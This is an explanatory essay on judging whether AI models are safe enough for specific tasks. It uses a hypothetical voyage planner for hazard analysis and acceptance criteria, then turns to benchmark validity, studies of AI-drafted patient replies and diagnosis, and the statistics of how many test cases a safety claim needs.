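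A safety engineer should review limits obtained in this way. For one combination of light, visibility and sun angle, the learned rules exclude speeds just above 44 km/h but permit some speeds above 57 km/h, and the engineer would want to know why the higher speeds are permitted.

Christensen and colleagues instead derive the whole domain from records of past operation. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes an anchor point. The method gives each anchor i a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 as a new state x moves away from it. It then combines all N functions into one score:

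α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a new state scores 0.5 with each of two anchors and 0 with all the others, its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A state is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The engineers choose what share of genuine operating states they will accept excluding by mistake, and the method finds the matching threshold from held-out records. If they know certain states are off limits, the algorithm narrows the nearby functions until those states score close to zero.

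The researchers tried this on preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domain they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test states that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But when they set the threshold to exclude 10% of genuine states, the method recognised only 59% of the test states inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either. Wrongly excluding a safe condition is usually less dangerous than including an unsafe one, but it would prevent operators from using the system in many conditions it could handle.

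The method's main limitation, as Christensen and colleagues point out, is that it identifies where data are plentiful rather than where operation is safe. If the cargo ship's officers had taken the same shortcut through dangerously shallow water for ten years and avoided grounding only by luck, their records would place that shortcut inside the domain. The method also needs numerical parameters, so it could handle draught and wave height but not the many ways an officer might word a request, which do not form a range.

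### Hazards in a draft plan

Once the company knows what the model is for and where it will work, it can look for ways the output could cause harm. Chemical plants have long done this with hazard and operability studies, or HAZOP. A team takes each flow in the plant and uses a set of guidewords to consider how it could deviate from what was intended. McDermid and colleagues list the guidewords as omission, commission (something happens when it should not), too much and "other than", as when a pipe carries the wrong substance. Engineers have adapted the method to software and to the vision systems of self-driving cars. McDermid and colleagues consider extending it to general-purpose models a research problem, because it is harder to define the intended behaviour of a model with so many uses.

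A written intended use makes this easier, because the team can compare the output with a particular job. For the voyage planner, the team could ask how each part of a draft might be missing, wrong, late, or plausible but false. Here is one constructed hazard of each kind:

| Deviation | In the draft plan | How it could lead to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The draft omits a warning about a new wreck beside the channel. | The officer does not know to avoid the wreck, and the ship hits it. |
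| Wrong | The draft ignores squat, the tendency of a moving ship to sit lower in shallow water. | The ship touches the bottom at the planned speed. |
| Late | The draft arrives 20 minutes before the ship must leave to catch the tide. | The officer approves it after a quick look and misses an error. |
| Plausible but false | The draft gives a tide height of 2.1 metres when the tide table gives 0.6. | The figure looks normal, so the officer does not look it up. |

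IMO lists nine main elements of a safe plan, so asking about four deviations for each gives 36 questions. Experienced navigators could probably work through them in a day or two. Plausible but false output deserves particular attention, because an officer would question a tide of 21 metres but not an incorrect one of 2.1 metres.

These questions do not cover harm from a draft that is exactly what the officer wanted, so the team should also ask who could be hurt if the model did its job perfectly. For example, if the officer asks for the fastest route, the model may correctly supply one that crosses a busy fishing ground at night. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating safety as whether a system does what people intend, because the intention itself can be hazardous.

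### Acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition that a system must meet before the deployer puts it to use. To write one for the false tide height, the company can start with the clearance under the keel:

clearance = charted depth + tide height − draught − squat

Suppose the charted depth at a shallow point is 7.2 metres, the draught is 6.5 metres and squat is 0.5 metres. With the invented tide height of 2.1 metres, the clearance appears to be a comfortable 2.3 metres. With the true height of 0.6 metres, it is 0.8 metres, which is below the company's minimum of 1 metre. The criterion could be:

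> No more than 1 in 1,000 drafts may contain a point where the clearance, recalculated from official charts and tide tables, is less than 1 metre.

For the missing wreck warning, there is no formula that gives the right answer, so people have to supply it:

> The drafts must include at least 499 of every 500 warnings that two experienced navigators, working separately, judged relevant to the voyage. On average, a draft may include no more than five irrelevant warnings.

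Without the limit on irrelevant warnings, the model could pass by copying every warning for the North Sea, and the officer might overlook the one about the wreck. The company would also need a rule for cases where the two navigators disagree, such as asking a third to decide.

Both criteria specify what counts as a failure, how testers will recognise it and how many failures are too many. The domain sets the test conditions. The number of test voyages needed to show that the model meets such strict limits is a separate, statistical question.

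The figure of 1 in 1,000 also needs justification. Suppose the ship makes 200 voyages a year, and the officer and master together catch nine out of ten drafts with too little clearance. The ship would then sail with a defective plan 200 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. Not all of these voyages would end in a grounding. But if the company used the model on 50 similar ships, one of them would sail with a defective plan about once a year. If officers and masters caught only half of the bad drafts, it would happen about five times a year. The company should therefore measure what share of the bad drafts its crews catch, and reconsider the criterion before extending the model to more ships.

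### Rules for components made for other purposes

Engineers have often had to decide whether to trust a component not designed for their system. Three industries have formal methods for making this decision, but each only partly suits a general-purpose AI model.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, a supplier can develop a component as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle the component will go into and the safety requirements the component will have to meet. The carmaker then checks those assumptions against the actual design. If one is false, somebody has to change the component or the car, or show that the difference does not matter.

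McDermid and colleagues say this procedure resembles the general evaluations that AI suppliers run, since both examine a component apart from its final use. But the supplier of a general model has made no assumption about clearance under a keel, so the shipping company has no such assumption to check. The procedure would work better for a firm selling a finished voyage-planning model, which could state, for example, that it assumes charts no more than 24 hours old and an officer who checks every draft.

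IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sets rules for "software of unknown provenance". This means generally available software that wasn't developed for use in medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. Manufacturers must identify the exact version they use. If a failure could injure someone, they must also specify what the software has to do and what it needs to run, consider how it could contribute to a hazard, and review the supplier's published list of known faults.

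A general-purpose model fits that description well, and a deployer could follow most of the procedure, but the list of faults would be less useful than it is for conventional software. A manufacturer who learns that a program fails on dates after 2038 can block those dates, but one who learns that a model sometimes invents tide heights still doesn't know which requests to block. It can also be hard to identify the exact version if the supplier runs and updates the model on its own computers.

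Nuclear plants in the United States use "commercial-grade dedication" to accept ordinary commercial parts for safety functions. The plant, or a specialist firm, identifies the part's critical characteristics, meaning the properties it needs to perform its safety function. For an electrical relay, these might include the voltage at which it closes, how quickly it responds and whether it still works during an earthquake. The plant then verifies these characteristics through its own tests and inspections, surveys of the supplier, observation of the manufacturing, or the part's record in service. The aim is reasonable assurance that the part will do its job as well as one made under a nuclear quality programme.

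The shipping company could use critical characteristics, such as "tide heights match the official tables". These are harder to test in a model than in a relay. If a relay closes at 24 volts and at 30, an engineer can be confident that it will close at 27, because its physics is simple and well understood. A model that reads two tide tables correctly may misread a third with a slightly different layout. Supplier surveys would also be difficult, since many AI companies keep their training data and methods secret. A good service record in other kinds of work would be weak evidence that a model can handle voyage plans.

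### How safe is safe enough

The company can calculate that a ship will sail with a defective plan once in 50 years, but it cannot tell from the calculation whether that is acceptable. One view is that society already has limits for this kind of risk and that AI should meet them. The other is that AI should be compared with how people do the work now.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take the first view. They write mainly about defence, but extend the argument to other safety-critical systems. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found quantitative risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should be at most about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Designers would have a far stricter target. Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical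 experts should estimate risks but not decide which ones the public must accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies are now, in effect, deciding for themselves how many deaths are acceptable.

Engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels, which specify how often a safety function may fail when needed. The function may fail up to once in 10 times at level 1 and up to once in 10,000 times at level 4. Khlaaf and Myers West want general-purpose models in safety-critical and defence systems to meet established thresholds of this kind.

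They reject average human performance as a substitute, for two main reasons. They argue that safety means the absence of unacceptable harm, and that a system can match people at a task while causing harm that people would not. They also argue that AI failures are unlike human ones and harder to predict, so an equal error rate does not mean an equal risk. They add that people have already used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable self-driving cars.

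The best reply is that a fixed threshold doesn't account for what happens if the system fails to meet it. As Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge, the older work on risk dealt with technologies such as nuclear power, where human labour was not an alternative. But a voyage planner takes over work from an officer who already makes mistakes, and those mistakes will continue if the company rejects the model. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that governments have not yet agreed on risk thresholds for AI, and that doing so can take years or decades. A shipping company following their advice today would therefore have to work out for itself which existing limit applied to a draft voyage plan.

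Some people prefer to compare a system with present practice, because the work will go on with or without it. Suppose the company audited its officers' own plans and found too little clearance in 1 of every 200. A model that made this error in 1 of every 1,000 plans would make it a fifth as often. If the company waited for a model that made it in only 1 of every 10,000, it would keep using the more dangerous method in the meantime. The argument is stronger when staff are short. The alternative to the model may then be a plan that one tired officer writes at two in the morning, just as the alternative to an AI message sorter in an understaffed hospital may be a message that nobody reads until the next day. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a human comparison too, calling for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

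The strongest objection to this view is that an average can hide the errors that matter most. Officers on 50 ships tend to make different mistakes on different days, and their masters have learned what to look for. One model could make the same unfamiliar mistake on all 50 ships in one night, after a change in the layout of a tide table. Its errors could also be rarer but larger, leaving a ship 3 metres short of water instead of 20 centimetres. The comparison also depends on which officers the model is compared with, so an owner who cut the crew and let their plans get worse would make the model easier to approve.

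Advocates of comparison can answer much of this objection by comparing each serious hazard separately, counting errors that affect many ships at once, and using a rested and competent officer as the standard, much as the British law does for drivers. That would also leave less room for the misleading human comparisons that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise. But it would not set an upper limit on total harm. A company that uses one model across a whole fleet needs such a limit because a single fault could affect every ship.

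The company could therefore require both that the model be no worse than a competent officer on any serious hazard and that the expected number of defective plans across the fleet stay below a fixed ceiling. If the model met the first requirement but not the second, the officers' own plans would probably exceed the ceiling too, and by a wider margin. At 1 error in 200 plans, and with the same checks, each ship would already be sailing with too little clearance about once every ten years. The company would then have to make its voyages safer whether or not it adopted the model.

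## What a general test score shows about a particular task

### Construct validity

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor or nurse to correct and send. A supplier advertises that its model correctly answers, say, 95% of a standard set of medical exam questions. Whether that score shows the model will draft good replies depends on the test's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what people take it to measure.

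Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for language models. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric for scoring the answers. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether an answer exactly matches the correct one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

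Several kinds of evidence can support a benchmark. Its questions should cover every important part of what it is meant to measure. Its scores should agree with those of similar tests (convergent validity) but not with those of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these last two checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The hospital is most interested in predictive validity, which is whether models that score higher on the exam also draft better replies.

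Benchmark developers often provide little evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

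The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also relied on judgement, and when two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a buyer still cannot assume that someone has checked a benchmark against real work.

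### From a score to a job

The manager's conclusion holds only if the exam questions resemble the job, the model had not already seen the answers, the hospital uses a prompt and tools similar to those used in the exam, and the people using the model don't change the result much.

An exam question usually includes every fact needed to answer it, but a patient may write only "still dizzy, is that normal with the new tablets?" A good reply might ask which tablets, what dose and whether the patient has fainted. A model could get every exam question right without showing that it would ask for missing information.

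The way test writers choose questions can also hide a weakness. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on AIME would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a hospital that tests a model only on well-written messages will learn little about how the model handles poorly written ones.

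Contamination occurs when test questions, or material very close to them, appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Suppliers train models on so much text that contamination can happen even when they act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in the maths benchmark GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues consider this a likely sign of contamination.

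A popular benchmark can also lose value even if its questions never leak. Developers try many techniques and keep those that raise the score, so over time their methods come to suit that test. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and checking regularly for contamination.

Recalling an answer from training is fine for some tasks, such as stating the usual dose of a common drug. Contamination matters when the score is supposed to show how the model handles new cases. The hospital has an advantage over benchmark developers here, because its old messages are private and so a supplier is unlikely to have trained on them.

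A test score applies to a model used with a particular prompt and set of tools. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, reports that software organising how a model works through a medical case raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points. A hospital that bought one of those models without the software could not expect the higher score. A hospital might also do better than the published score by giving the model access to its records.

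Most exams test a model alone, so their scores don't reflect what people do when they use it. When a hospital uses a model to draft replies to patients' messages, the patient decides what to write and a clinician decides what to keep of the draft. The clinician may correct a dangerous sentence or miss it, and may also delete a correct one. Measuring how these decisions affect the patient requires a trial with people.

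### Drafted replies to patients

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested models on the very job the manager has in mind. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, started with about 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural US hospital system. They used most of these for training and scored the models on three much smaller sets:

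- 300 real messages, with replies that four paid clinicians wrote without the usual time pressure
- 300 real messages, with the replies that 196 clinicians had actually sent
- 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers made from real ones after removing identifying details, with replies from three clinicians

For each message, another model compared the draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It agreed with human experts 96% of the time. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The researchers combined them into one score:

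edit score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a prompt describing eight things clinicians' replies often contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and plans in case the patient gets worse. It had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an edit score of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that a model like this would reduce clinicians' edits by about a quarter.

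That conclusion needs care, because the formula compares editing the draft with deleting it and writing a new reply. Suppose the clinician wants to send 100 words. With a recall of 0.43, the draft supplies 43 of them, and with a precision of 0.20, it must be about 215 words long. The clinician deletes 172 words and writes 57, for a total of 229 words of changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing 100 words would be 315 words of changes, so the saving is about 27%, close to the reported figure. But a clinician who started with a blank page would only have to write the 100 words.

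This helps to explain why the university's announcement sounds gloomier than the paper. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. The study estimated edits and did not time anyone, but this is possible, since reading a paragraph carefully enough to know it should be deleted takes longer than deleting it.

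NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message, although reviewing the drafts might offset the gain. In NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians could start from the draft or write their own reply. A hospital with a similar system should record how often clinicians choose the draft, since an average over only the drafts they use could leave out many that they reject.

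The Dartmouth study's most useful result for safety concerns what the drafts contained. Seegmiller and colleagues counted how often replies included each kind of content. These figures come from three small models that a hospital could run itself, each with about 8 billion parameters:

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models with a plain instruction | Models after the researchers' specialised training |
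|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Given a plain instruction, the models usually offered an assessment and a plan, whereas clinicians often asked for more information. A model could therefore reassure the dizzy patient about the wrong tablets. Exam questions that supply every fact would not have revealed this problem. The researchers reduced it by training the models on examples that rewarded each kind of content, so it was not a fixed limit of the technology.

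The study also shows that a draft's usefulness depends heavily on who is using it. For 40 messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The average edit score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's. Clinicians disagreed particularly about treatment plans and about whether to tell patients what to do if symptoms got worse, since some thought such advice burdened patients more than it helped.

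The score counts a sensible alternative and a dangerous mistake as the same kind of mismatch, so it cannot show whether the best model drafts replies as well as a colleague does. Medicine allows more than one good answer, which may explain why a colleague's reply differs, but a model's reply may differ because it is wrong. The hospital would need clinicians to read the mismatches and decide which could cause harm.

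The test messages also affected the results. With every method the researchers tried on the small models, the average edit score was lower on the 300 real messages with specially written replies than on the 100 partly synthetic ones. With a plain instruction, it was 0.10 on the real messages and 0.16 on the others. Different clinicians wrote the two sets of replies, which may explain some of the gap. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested the commercial models only on the partly synthetic messages, so Gemini might also score below its 0.26 on real ones. Those models date from 2025, though, and newer ones may do better.

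### An older failure with a purpose-built product

Purpose-built software can fail for similar reasons. Epic, the health-records company, sold a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

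A study of a sepsis alert model covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The alerts caught just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group a warning was most likely to help.

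Epic had reported much better results on a common measure, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

Epic built its sepsis model for this one task and tested it on real patients, but the results did not carry over to this hospital. The problem is therefore not limited to general-purpose models. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how staff record information, and researchers can define sepsis and its onset in different ways. A model still needs a local test even if it is labeled a "sepsis model" or "medical AI".

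### Strong results in diagnosis

The best recent evidence for general models comes from tests that resemble medical work much more closely than exams do. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses general language models to diagnose patients step by step.

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system being tested starts with a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, called the gatekeeper, replies from the full case record. If the system orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. A third model then scores the final diagnosis against the correct one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

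This design addresses one of the main weaknesses of exam questions, because a system receives a vital fact only if it asks for it. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts who work on the case together, and updates its theories as results arrive.

The system did far better than the doctors in the study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results:

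| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---:|---:|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft also reported that a cheaper version scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

The physicians' scores show how much test conditions can matter. On the complex cases, MAI-DxO was right nearly four times as often as doctors without references, but just over twice as often as doctors who had them. Both margins are large, but the doctors were generalists working alone, and hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the system led on those too, by 33 percentage points.

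An accident of scoring is unlikely to explain so large a lead. The study shows that general models, with suitable software around them, can gather information in a text simulation and reach the right diagnosis more often than individual generalist doctors. A hospital that ignored this result because the cases were simulated might deprive patients of help. Even if only a third of the lead on emergency cases carried over to practice, 11 more of every 100 emergency patients would get the right diagnosis.

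A second study used the records of real emergency patients. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a general reasoning model from OpenAI at three points, from the patient's first assessment to admission. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model was a preview version of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, so current models might well do better.

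These records were as untidy as hospital records usually are, which addresses a common complaint about earlier tests. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. However, the model worked only from written documentation, after somebody had already spoken to the patient, noticed what mattered and typed it up. A patient at home who describes chest pain as "a bit of indigestion" gives a model much less information.

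A hospital that wanted to use such a system would still need to show that it works when the information comes from frightened or forgetful patients instead of a gatekeeper with the full record. The hospital would also need to know which diagnoses the system misses. At 80% accuracy, one patient in five gets the wrong answer, and missing a heart attack does far more harm than missing a mild virus. The doctors in the study missed more cases overall than the system did, but the hospital should compare their miss rates for each dangerous condition.

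A validation study would also have to find out what doctors do with MAI-DxO's advice. They might accept a wrong diagnosis because it is well argued, or reject a right one because they distrust the software. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better or faster treatment, and Microsoft's study did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. In *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates advises doctors to treat such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

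Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers want standard tests built around clinical tasks before hospitals use such systems. Microsoft's benchmark is closer to such a test than an exam is, but it covers diagnosis, so the manager could not use it to judge whether a model can draft a reply about a repeat prescription.

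### General and specialised models

Recent results suggest that models trained for medicine often do no better than general ones at medical work. In the Dartmouth study, the best specialised model was trained on the hospital system's own conversations and scored 0.25 on the partly synthetic messages. Without any training on those conversations, Gemini scored 0.26 with a written prompt, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 with only a plain instruction.

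Progress in general models also carried over to a specialised medical task in tests of Microsoft's diagnostic software, MAI-DxO. Microsoft's researchers tried it with models from several companies, and it did best with OpenAI's general models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors in diagnosing complex cases*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's software added to it.

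Specialised training raised the small models' edit score on the real messages from 0.10 to 0.14 and taught them to ask questions. The best of them matched much larger commercial models and was small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, which matters when messages contain private information. But a specialised model may be built on a base model that is weaker than newer general models, so its extra training has to make up the difference.

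It is sensible to test both general and specialised models on the same local cases. A claim that general models always perform better would deserve as much scepticism as the report that the maritime model Llamarine outperformed commercial ones. Gemini and the specialised model differed by 0.01 on 100 messages, which is much too little to show that either is better.

### How to use a general score

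A general score is most useful for choosing which models to test locally. A hospital can't try every model on its own messages, and a strong general model is more likely to do well than a weak one, as Microsoft's experience suggests. The manager could start with the benchmarks closest to her task, pick four or five of the highest-scoring models that meet the hospital's limits on price and privacy, and test those on real messages.

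She should keep several candidates rather than just take the model at the top of the list. In the Dartmouth study, Claude led Gemini by 0.25 to 0.23 with a plain instruction, but Gemini led by 0.26 to 0.22 when the prompt described what a good reply might contain. Those gaps may be due to chance, given how few messages there were, but small differences on a published benchmark may be no more reliable.

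A low score can sometimes be enough to reject a model for a task, although a high score is not enough to approve it. If a model often gets the standard doses of common drugs wrong, the hospital can decide without a local trial not to use it for replies about medicines. The manager should first check why the model scored badly. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, and a model can lose marks for the format even when its answer is correct.

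Scores can also help a hospital notice problems when it changes models. Saint-Luc in Brussels uses medical exam questions as the first of several checks on a new version. If the new version does much worse than the old one, the hospital can investigate before any doctor spends time on it. The hospital still goes on to the other checks when the new version does as well as the old one.

Published errors are often more useful than the score. From the Dartmouth results, the manager would know to include many messages that leave out the drug or the dose, and to count how many drafts include a request for the missing detail. If a supplier publishes only an average score, she can ask to see the wrong answers and look for the kinds that would be dangerous in her hospital.

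A good general test score and a quick trial may be enough evidence for using a model on tasks where mistakes do little harm. But when a hospital uses a model to draft replies to patients, it most needs to know how often a draft will contain a dangerous mistake that the clinician misses, and a general score can't show that. To estimate this rate, the hospital needs a trial that uses enough of its own messages to detect rare errors and includes the clinicians who will use the drafts.

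## How many test cases a safety claim needs

Dangerous mistakes are usually rare, so a test has to be large to catch any. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, ran into this problem when they tested whether general-purpose models could pick out urgent messages from patients at an epilepsy clinic.

### Urgent messages at an epilepsy clinic

In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues drew 503 messages at random from 5,827 that adult patients or their carers had sent to a clinic between January 2016 and February 2020. They gave six models the same written instructions and no worked examples, so they needed labels only for the test. Five neurologists who specialised in epilepsy each marked the messages as urgent or non-urgent, after practising on 50 others until they agreed closely.

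The five neurologists agreed on 384 of the 503 messages and called 13 of those urgent. Five of the six models caught all 13, while GPT-OSS 20B missed four. Moura Junior and colleagues conclude that a clinic can trust such systems to rule out urgency, since they missed no truly urgent message.

Thirteen cases are too few to support that conclusion. For the five models with perfect scores, the researchers' 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of urgent messages that a model catches) runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Even a model that missed one urgent message in four would catch all 13 about 2% of the time.

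The models also did worse when the researchers took the majority vote of the neurologists as the right answer. This brought in the 119 messages on which the neurologists had disagreed. At least three of the five had called 47 of these urgent, which raised the number of urgent messages from 13 to 60. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Model | Missed, of 13 urgent by unanimous vote | Missed, of 60 urgent by majority vote | False alarms, of 443 non-urgent by majority vote |
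|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 7 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 11 | 53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 13 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 15 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4 | 26 | 23 |

Five models that had looked equally safe now missed between 1 and 15 urgent messages each, all of them among the messages the neurologists disputed. A clinic cannot leave such messages out, because somebody has to decide what to do with each one.

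Choosing by overall accuracy would have led the clinic to the wrong model. GPT-OSS 20B had the highest accuracy under both standards but missed more urgent messages than any other model. Under the unanimous standard it scored 96.9%, while a program that marked every message non-urgent would have scored 96.6%.

The researchers stopped at 503 messages partly because their main measure was negative predictive value, the chance that a message marked non-urgent is non-urgent. They calculated that 500 messages would let them estimate it to within one or two percentage points. They expected only about 15 urgent messages, so they knew their sensitivity estimates would be much less certain. If a model's true sensitivity was 95%, they had only about a 45% chance of showing that it was above 80%. They had to weigh the benefit of a larger sample against the neurologists' limited time.

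Negative predictive value is a weak measure of safety when most messages are routine, although the compromise is understandable. Under the majority standard, GPT-OSS 20B had a negative predictive value of 0.94 but missed 26 of 60 urgent messages.

*Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) describes a later, larger test at Mass General Brigham, in which GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages among 1,303. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 0.75 to 1.00 with 13 urgent cases, and the same method gives 0.973 to 1.00 with 134. The highest miss rate consistent with the results therefore fell from about 25% to 2.7%. About 10% of the messages in the larger test were labeled urgent, close to the 12% under the majority vote in the smaller test, so the urgent ones probably included some disputed messages.

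This is a strong result for a model that had no training on the task. But at a miss rate of 2.7%, a clinic that receives 300 urgent messages a year could miss eight of them. Newer models may well do better, but the hospital would need an even larger test to show it.

### What a perfect score proves

The general rule for a test with no failures takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets n cases right in a row is

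(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long run of successes is unlikely. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that makes no mistakes in 300 cases could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. (This bound puts the whole 5% on one side. The intervals for the epilepsy study put 2.5% on each side, so they are slightly wider.)

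The same formula gives the number of cases a deployer needs for a given claim, if the model makes no mistakes at all:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Messages to collect if 3% are urgent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 1,000,000 |

The last column matters because routine messages can't be used to test whether a model misses urgent ones. If 3% of messages are urgent, a hospital has to collect about 10,000 messages (299 / 0.03) to get 299 urgent ones. If five doctors each spent a minute on every message, labelling them would take more than 800 hours of doctors' time. In the epilepsy study, the neurologists unanimously called 13 of the 503 messages urgent. At that rate, all 5,827 eligible messages from four years would have included only about 150 urgent ones.

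Large tests are much easier to run when software can check the answers. The shipping company imagined earlier wanted at most 1 in 1,000 draft voyage plans to leave too little water under the ship. It would need to test 2,995 drafts, which one ship making 200 voyages a year would take about 15 years to produce. But the company could run the model on thousands of past or simulated voyages in its operating area, and a program could recalculate every clearance from the charts and tide tables.

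Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report with no harmful events to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule also works for subgroups, but warns that it can make an unseen side effect appear more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, so 134 successes do not mean that GPT-5 misses 2% of urgent messages.

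Subgroups can be very small even in a fairly large test. The neurologists' instructions gave an abnormal laboratory result as an example of an urgent matter. Yet of the 60 messages that were urgent by majority vote, 40 were medical questions or covered several topics, 19 were about prescriptions, one was a referral request, and none was about test results. The score therefore could not show whether a model would miss urgent messages about test results. Even if a model caught all 19 urgent prescription messages, its true miss rate for such messages could still be as high as about 15%.

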